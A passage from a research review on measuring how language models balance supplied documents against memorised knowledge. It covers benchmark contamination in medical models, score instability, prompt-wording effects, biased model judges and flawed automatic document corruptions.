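| gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned on the questions | 18.8 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the rate in every case, but models without fine-tuning also reproduced many options. They may have seen the questions in earlier training or guessed the options. For example, if three options are common antibiotics, the fourth is probably another. Fine-tuning could also make a model better at guessing what an examiner would write. Running the same test on unseen exam questions would help separate better guessing from memorisation.

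One model showed clearer signs of memorisation. Given the first 50 tokens of a MedQA training question, the published version of PMC-LLaMA 13B reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 18.2% of cases. The version that Li and colleagues fine-tuned themselves did so in 3.0% of cases. They suspect that the original developers trained the published version for too long.

Memorising training questions doesn't by itself improve a score on different questions. Fine-tuning raised Meditron-7B from 27.0% to 47.1% on MedQA questions it had not trained on, so the model must have learned something more general, if only how to answer exam questions. Benchmark scores become misleading when the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data.

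Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, tried to detect memorised answers by changing the question and leaving the document alone. For example, a question about which of two films came out first could be changed to ask which came out last. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered questions, even though it could say that it didn't know.

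Fang and colleagues see this as heavy reliance on memorised answers, but their own closed-book results point to another explanation:

| Model | Right answers to the original HotpotQA questions without documents | Original answer to the altered question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 40% |
| Phi-4 | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 37% |

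GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could answer the most questions without documents, yet they repeated the original answer least often. If memory were the main cause of the repetition, they should have repeated it most often. The original answer was also still in the document, so a model that failed to account for the change in the question could have found it there.

Their test with reworded questions is ambiguous too. When the researchers rephrased the questions in one dataset without changing their meaning, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, which could mean it had memorised the original wording. But Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% on the same rephrased questions, so some of them may have become clearer.

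Linguistics puzzles offer tighter control over what a model needs from its context. In the puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences and then translates new ones. For each sentence, the researchers computed a Question Damage Score:

Question Damage Score = number of questions that need a word found only in that sentence

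In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one sentence contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one sentence scored above zero. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring sentence from each puzzle and, in a separate version, a random sentence. They told the models to reply "N/A" if information was missing, but they rarely did so.

For 21 of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on a shortened version as on the original, even though Gemini had judged the shortened version unsolvable when shown the answers. Its score rose on seven of these, including a Cherokee puzzle where it went from 70% to 90%.

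Majmudar and Filatova don't claim that Gemini had memorised the solutions, and the results could have more ordinary causes. A deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so the overall score can stay the same even if the model can no longer answer those. A solver may also work out a missing word from parts that appear in other words. The rises could be chance, because the researchers ran each version only once. To find out whether Gemini remembers the solutions, they could look at the damaged questions separately and write new puzzles of the same kind.

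### Why domain models run a greater risk

Medical models memorise more of their training text than researchers have reported for general models. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to medical text being more uniform than the text general models train on, and to developers often combining several similar question sets for fine-tuning.

The same few question sets also serve as the standard tests. Developers normally train on one part of a set and test on another, but the parts are easy to mix up. For example, the answers to the official MedMCQA test are not public, so researchers commonly use the validation questions as the test. A developer who trains on every question with a public answer has also trained on that test.

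Training on benchmark questions can distort a comparison between a domain model and its general counterpart, which is less likely to have seen the questions as often or as late in training. Suppose a medical model and its general counterpart both get 90 of 100 four-option questions right with the correct documents. Without documents, the general model gets 50 right and the medical model gets 70, because it trained on 20 questions it could not otherwise answer. Corrected for guessing, closed-book retention is 38% for the general model and 69% for the medical one. The medical model looks far more robust, but the extra 20 answers may be of no use outside the test.

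Further training may not remove the problem. Li and colleagues compared the long passages that Meditron-7B could reproduce before and after fine-tuning. Between 62% and 87% of the memorised passages from clinical guidelines were common to both versions, depending on the length of the prompt. However, 192 of the 400 guideline passages they read were the same website disclaimer rather than medical knowledge.

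### Looking for contamination

Developers who have the training data can search it for test questions. *MedLLM* (2026) reports such a search for a small medical model, whose developers had selected training text that resembled medical benchmarks. They found no exact copies of test questions and only 22 passages with a 20-word overlap, all of them common biomedical phrases.

The developers acknowledge that text selected this way could still contain the answers in different words. They argue that it didn't, because the model's scores barely rose on two sets of exam questions and rose mainly on PubMedQA, where the answer is in the supplied abstract. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model with under a billion parameters might fail the exam questions even after training on the relevant facts.

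An auditor without access to the training data can check whether extra context helps a model predict a text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, asked models to predict words of a document with and without excerpts from similar documents. For a patent that the small model Pythia-410M had trained on, the excerpts corrected two of its predictions and spoiled eleven. For a patent outside its training data, they corrected ten and spoiled one. Extra context seems to disturb the recall of memorised text, so a memorised benchmark could make a model look worse at using context than it is.

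Across 11 open models, this method ranked a collection the model had been trained on above one it hadn't about 95% of the time. The signal usually remained after fine-tuning, so the method might work for a medical model with open weights. It was unreliable for the newest commercial models Lau and colleagues tried. Two Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For strong models in general, the excerpts may change too few predictions to measure.

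### Controls for a medical test

Two baselines, a closed-book run and a classifier that sees only the questions, separate much of what a corrupted-context score combines. On BioASQ, the models did well closed-book and the classifier did not, which suggests that the models knew the answers. For multiple-choice exams, researchers can also hide the options, as *From Small to Large* (2026) does with 2,576 medical questions. A model that knows the answer should often be able to give it without seeing them.

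Newly written questions about established facts can show whether a model knows a fact or has memorised the question, which neither baseline can do. Yan, Li and Li (2026) collect new clinical cases every week in *LiveMedBench*, and 84% of the 38 models they tested did worse on cases from after the models' training cutoffs. They take this to confirm that contamination is a widespread risk. But newer cases might also be harder or depend on recent medical knowledge, so comparing models with different cutoffs on the same cases would help.

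Researchers can test reading alone with invented facts, such as a plausible dose of a made-up drug. Fang and colleagues came close to this by rewriting evidence to support a false answer, changing "Dubai" to "Mars" in one example. Most models' scores fell, but a model may reject "Mars" just because it is absurd.

The general counterpart can serve as a reference for how hard each question is. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, used this idea on a model that fills in missing values in tables. They gave it a context with no useful information, made up of copies of the same row with every possible answer. Then they compared its error with that of the model before fine-tuning:

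Change in error = error after fine-tuning − error before fine-tuning

If a row is easy for both versions of the model, the error barely changes between them. A large drop in error on a training row suggests that the model memorised it. Moderate signs of memorisation appeared in 8 of 10 tasks, but they largely disappeared under realistic training conditions.

A medical model's lead over its general counterpart isn't enough to show memorisation, because medical training should also help it answer questions it has never seen. Researchers could compare its lead on questions from its training data with its lead on new questions about the same facts. If the lead is 20 points on the old questions and 8 on the new ones, about 12 points probably come from having seen the old questions. Researchers could use the general model's scores to check whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones,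 as long as that model hasn't seen the old ones too.

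## When averages, prompts and tasks mislead

Even with good questions, a corrupted-context test can be unreliable, because the result also depends on how researchers average the scores, word the prompt, mark the answers and alter the documents.

### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) showed this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by putting meaningless text before exam questions. They made pseudo-words out of random letters, removed any that are common in English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four sets: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), GPQA (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions).

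Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each context. This gave the researchers an accuracy for each question, from which they calculated two measures:

Change on a question = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

Instability = average size of the changes, ignoring whether they are gains or losses

Worst-tail degradation = average loss on the 10% of questions that lost the most

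Four invented questions show what these measures add:

| Question | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The drop in average accuracy is 0, so the model looks perfectly robust by that measure, but its instability is (50 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25 points. With only four questions, the worst tail is the worst quarter rather than the worst tenth, and accuracy there fell by 50 points.

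The real models behaved somewhat like this. In 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, average accuracy moved by less than 3 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
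| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Mistral's average on GPQA fell by only 3.0 points, but on the worst tenth of the questions it lost 53.2.

Chance alone produces some instability. A model that gets a question right half the time might answer correctly in 12 of 20 tries without the text and 8 of 20 with it. Even if the text had no effect, the two scores would differ by about 13 points on average. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation even more, because the questions with the largest apparent losses include some where the score fell only by chance.

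To estimate this noise, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which both sets of answers came from the 20 that the model had given without the text, so any difference between the sets was due to chance. They then subtracted the average simulated result from the real one. On GPQA, this lowered worst-tail degradation from 65.3 to 53.2 for Mistral and from 28.9 to 12.2 for GPT-5.5, which means more than half of GPT-5.5's raw figure was noise.

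As a check, they picked out the worst questions using half the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The loss for Mistral was then 61.7 points, so 53.2 may be too low. Both figures are imprecise because the worst tenth of GPQA was only 19 questions. The 95% interval for the second estimate runs from 40.0 to 74.8.

The changes were repeatable within a model but not shared between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's answers correlated with those in the other half at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.00 between different models. Researchers therefore can't fix the problem by removing a standard list of fragile questions, and a medical model may fail on different questions than its general counterpart.

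Post-training may also make a model less stable. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B scored about the same on MMLU without extra text (72.5 and 73.8), but worst-tail degradation was 13.7 points for the base version and 21.3 for the post-trained one. Zhang and colleagues did not test any domain-adapted models.

These results make it harder to interpret counts of right answers that turn wrong when a model is given a false document, because some of those answers might have changed with any text of that length. Researchers could estimate how many by adding a condition with meaningless text of the same length.

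To fix this, researchers can ask each question many times and report instability and worst-tail degradation alongside the average. For 500 questions, this requires 20,000 answers per model instead of 1,000, and the padding alone comes to 100 million tokens. It takes much less computation with multiple-choice questions and open models, because researchers can read the probability of the right option directly. They should also test models with reasoning if people will use them that way. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4.

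### What "answer only from the context" measures

An instruction to use only the context can keep a model from giving answers it has memorized. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 37 different questions, mostly about well-known subjects. Some questions were repeated, making 147 runs per condition. When the prompt included passages, the model had to answer only from them and reply "Not enough information" if they were insufficient. When it included none, the model was told to use its own knowledge.

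| Context | Instruction | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Use only the context | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | Use only the context | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| None | Use your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer every time, as the prompt instructed. A test of knowledge robustness would give it the lowest possible score, even though it could answer 83.7% of the questions from memory. A model that followed the prompt less closely would have answered from memory and scored higher.

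Even the retrieved passages made the model miss some questions it had answered correctly without them. Without context, it correctly said that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when given passages that didn't mention this, it replied that it did not have enough information.

Fasolino's conclusion that context replaces the model's knowledge rather than competing with it is too general, because the model was given passages only with the strict instruction. Fasolino did not test irrelevant passages with permission to answer from memory. The closed-book score also isn't strictly comparable with the other two, as Fasolino acknowledges, because the instruction changed along with the context.

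This matters for domain models because further training can change how well a model follows instructions. Suppose a medical version of Llama answered 60% of questions correctly when given irrelevant passages and the strict instruction, while the general version answered 0% correctly. The medical model would look far more robust, but the training might only have made it worse at following instructions.

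Researchers can separate a model's knowledge from its instruction-following by running each document condition twice, once with the instruction to "use only the context" and once with permission to use memory. This doubles the number of runs, and the strict instruction can't be applied when there is no context.

### Changing the wording

Small changes in phrasing can reverse a result. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the real capital in their tests with false capitals. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when asked a plain question, but did so 95.0% of the time when it had to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2.1% and 95.2%. "Of course" may lead the models to answer from memory by suggesting that the answer is common knowledge, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

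These are the largest differences among the five phrasings, so a typical rewording would matter less. The researchers also gave every model plain text without a chat template, although people normally use the tuned models with one. Still, someone who tried only the plain question would have concluded that Qwen3-14B always follows its context.

The effect of post-training is just as hard to summarise. It shifted Qwen3 models and the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 in opposite directions. The Reasoning versions of Ministral 3, made from the same base models as the Instruct versions, became 5.0 points less likely to answer from memory. The effect also varied by subject within a single model. Post-training made Qwen3-8B 59.8 points less likely to answer from memory when asked who wrote a book, but 5.2 points more likely when asked about capitals.

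Stricter wording doesn't reliably help either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested three wordings of the instruction telling models which source to use, from "try to" to "you MUST". Compared with the weakest wording, the strongest raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.7 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

The best prompt for one model can be a bad one for another. In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) wrote four versions of the evidence for each of 40 questions. A model should answer when the evidence is present, with or without irrelevant passages, decline when it is missing, and point out the conflict when a second passage contradicts the first. Of the two prompts, one described these options, and the other also asked the model to classify the evidence before choosing.

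| Model | Prompt | Declined when evidence was missing | Pointed out the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classify first | 20% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 100% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 90% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Either | 100% | 95% |

Qwen and Llama look similar with the plain prompt. With the other prompt, Qwen usually reports a conflict when the evidence is only missing, and Llama usually fails to report real conflicts. A comparison of a domain model with its general counterpart could be just as sensitive to the prompt.

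Researchers can address this by testing several wordings and reporting the range of results. Fouilhé and colleagues tested five phrasings on 31 models, which required 155 tests of 2,000 prompts each. The range also depends on which wordings the researchers try. A hospital that always uses the same prompt can test only that one, but it must repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

### The same conflict in different tasks

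Sun and colleagues also kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They first determined which answer a model believed by asking about each possible answer in several ways. They then gave it a passage that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the absurd passage might attribute them to a dance party.

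These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on three of the five tasks:

| Task | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |

(The copying score gives partial credit for partly correct answers.)

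The contradictions barely affected copying but seriously hurt performance on the other two tasks. A researcher who ran only the second task would conclude that Qwen relies too much on its memory, while the third task alone would suggest that it relies too much on its context. Both conclusions would be partly right, since the model had trouble restricting itself to either source when the two disagreed. Its success at copying suggests that it could find the relevant sentence in the contradictory passages, so unreadable text probably didn't cause its errors on the other tasks.

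The much stronger GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty. When told to answer from memory, it scored 89.2 with passages that agreed with it, 33.7 with plausible contradictions and 71.8 with absurd ones.

Making a model more sensitive to context can therefore improve its results on one task and worsen them on another. When the researchers added an explanation of why the plausible contradiction was right, Qwen's score rose from 47.2 to 57.4 on the passage-only task and fell from 48.5 to 28.1 on the memory-only one.

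Developers should therefore test the task that the model will perform. Extracting a dose from a patient's record is close to copying, whereas checking whether that dose is safe also requires medical knowledge. Each task needs its own test, because a good result on one is weak evidence of how the model will do on the others. Tailoring the conflicts to each model's beliefs can also leave few questions. 7,250 remained for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B.

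### Judges that already know the answer

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-text answers against a reference answer. In a conflict test, the reference may be deliberately false, and the grading model, like the model being tested, may rely on its memory instead of the text it is given.

In an example Sun and colleagues found, a passage said that most toothache can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer to whether home treatment is possible was yes. A model answered yes and repeated the passage faithfully, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. With so few answers, a handful of disputed ones could account for the gap.

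Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide stronger evidence. They replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges whether a given answer matched the reference. Half of the answers did. These are some of the judges' accuracies on science questions when the researchers picked the wrong reference at random from answers of the same type:

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
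|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that ignored the false reference and marked from memory would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, which is closer to the second case. The judges' most common error was also to reject answers that matched the false reference.

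The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that the judge believed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. It was also smaller when the false reference was plausible (22.0 points for GPT-4o). Worked examples, detailed instructions and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The researchers consider this a fundamental limitation of language models as judges, but GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, so a better judge can largely avoid it.

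A judge biased toward its own knowledge can make a model seem to rely on memory more than it does. Suppose a model gives the document's false answer to 80 of 100 conflict questions, and the judge wrongly rejects 20 of those answers. The measured context-following rate is then 60% instead of 80%. Tests that count the true answer as correct should be less affected, because the judge's knowledge and the reference agree.

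To avoid this bias, Sun and colleagues turned most of their tasks into multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. But this format excludes free-text answers and lets models guess from the options. Researchers who want free-text answers can first test the judge on false references. For this test they need answers whose correct marks they already know, and Lee and colleagues had people review all of their answers by hand.

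### Faulty corruptions

A false document can also fail to state what its makers intended. Many tests alter documents by automatic substitution. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) takes a passage that contains the answer and replaces every occurrence of the answer with another of the same type (name, date, number, organisation or place).

The software misses some occurrences of the original answer. A model can then give that answer by reading the passage, and the test will count it as memory. Goyal and colleagues noticed these misses in NQ-Swap, a widely used set of such passages, and warn that they make the text incoherent and distort estimates of how much models rely on context.

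A medical document would be especially easy to alter incompletely. Suppose a page correctly gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 30 mg and tells patients to take no more than three 10 mg tablets a day. If a program changes 30 mg to 45 mg but leaves the tablet limit unchanged, a model that answers 30 mg might have remembered the dose or calculated it from the tablet limit.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 altered passages, and even their published examples have problems. In one, the program replaced Chicago with Amritsar, so the passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. In another, the expected answer is now Sri Lanka, but the altered passage as printed still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This may be a misprint. They checked 200 passages and found no original answers left, but all 200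 came from one of their two source datasets, and the Maldives passage came from the other.

Their automatic checks confirm only that the new name is present, the old one is gone and the length is reasonable, so "Amritsar, Illinois" passes even though Amritsar is in India. The program also doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, so a passage may refer to a woman as "he" after a swap. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that substitutions can break a passage's grammar, which alone may lower performance. A model might also reject a passage because it makes no sense, and a test would then count careful reading as reliance on memory.

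These faults may have exaggerated how often models keep an answer from memory when a text contradicts it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and gave the models real documents containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the document gave the illness as cholera. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Earlier work with substituted answers had reported up to 20% on one set and 75% on another.

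Better documents explain only part of the difference. The earlier work also tested older models and contradicted their correct answers, which may be harder to change than wrong ones. The models given real documents didn't always switch to the correct answer either. On average, about a fifth of their answers matched neither the document nor their original answer.

In the same experiments, models were more likely to keep their wrong answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document. An incomplete substitution creates this situation, because the answer it leaves in the document is usually the one the model has memorised.

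Real documents avoid the faults of substitution, but a true document contradicts a model's memory only when the model is wrong, and better models are wrong less often. From one set of 7,785 trivia questions, Kortukov and colleagues could use 2,555 for Llama 2 7B and only 1,185 for Mixtral. True documents also can't show whether a model resists false ones. To test that, researchers need real documents that are wrong, such as the web pages in *HealthContradict*, and experts to identify them.

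Another remedy is to make the text easier to alter. Goyal and colleagues wrote their biographies to a common pattern so that a simple program could change every mention correctly. But uniform biographies don't much resemble the varied documents people give to models.

Language models can write fluent false passages, but using them creates other problems. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) used the main model it tested to write the false passages, so it could not rule out that the model found its own writing easier to judge. The researchers partly addressed this by testing models from another family on the same passages. They also warn that model-written text is often more predictable and uniform than human misinformation, and so may be a poor substitute for it.

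Human checks catch errors that programs miss. Wang and colleagues, who proposed that models should report both answers in a conflict, had five people review their generated conflicts. The reviewers found 96% of the items perfectly clear in one task but only 83.5% in another. Some items failed because the question had more than one right answer, as when several people hold the title of chief scientist. The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another, so these percentages are uncertain.

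Deswal was stricter and rebuilt every contradictory passage according to six rules. Each passage had to be grammatical, answer the question directly with an alternative of the same type, contradict the original evidence and leave out the original answer. It also had to alter the original claim where possible and give no hint of a conflict. Two people reviewed all the items without seeing the intended labels, and both recognised every conflict. But the test has only 40 questions, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points.
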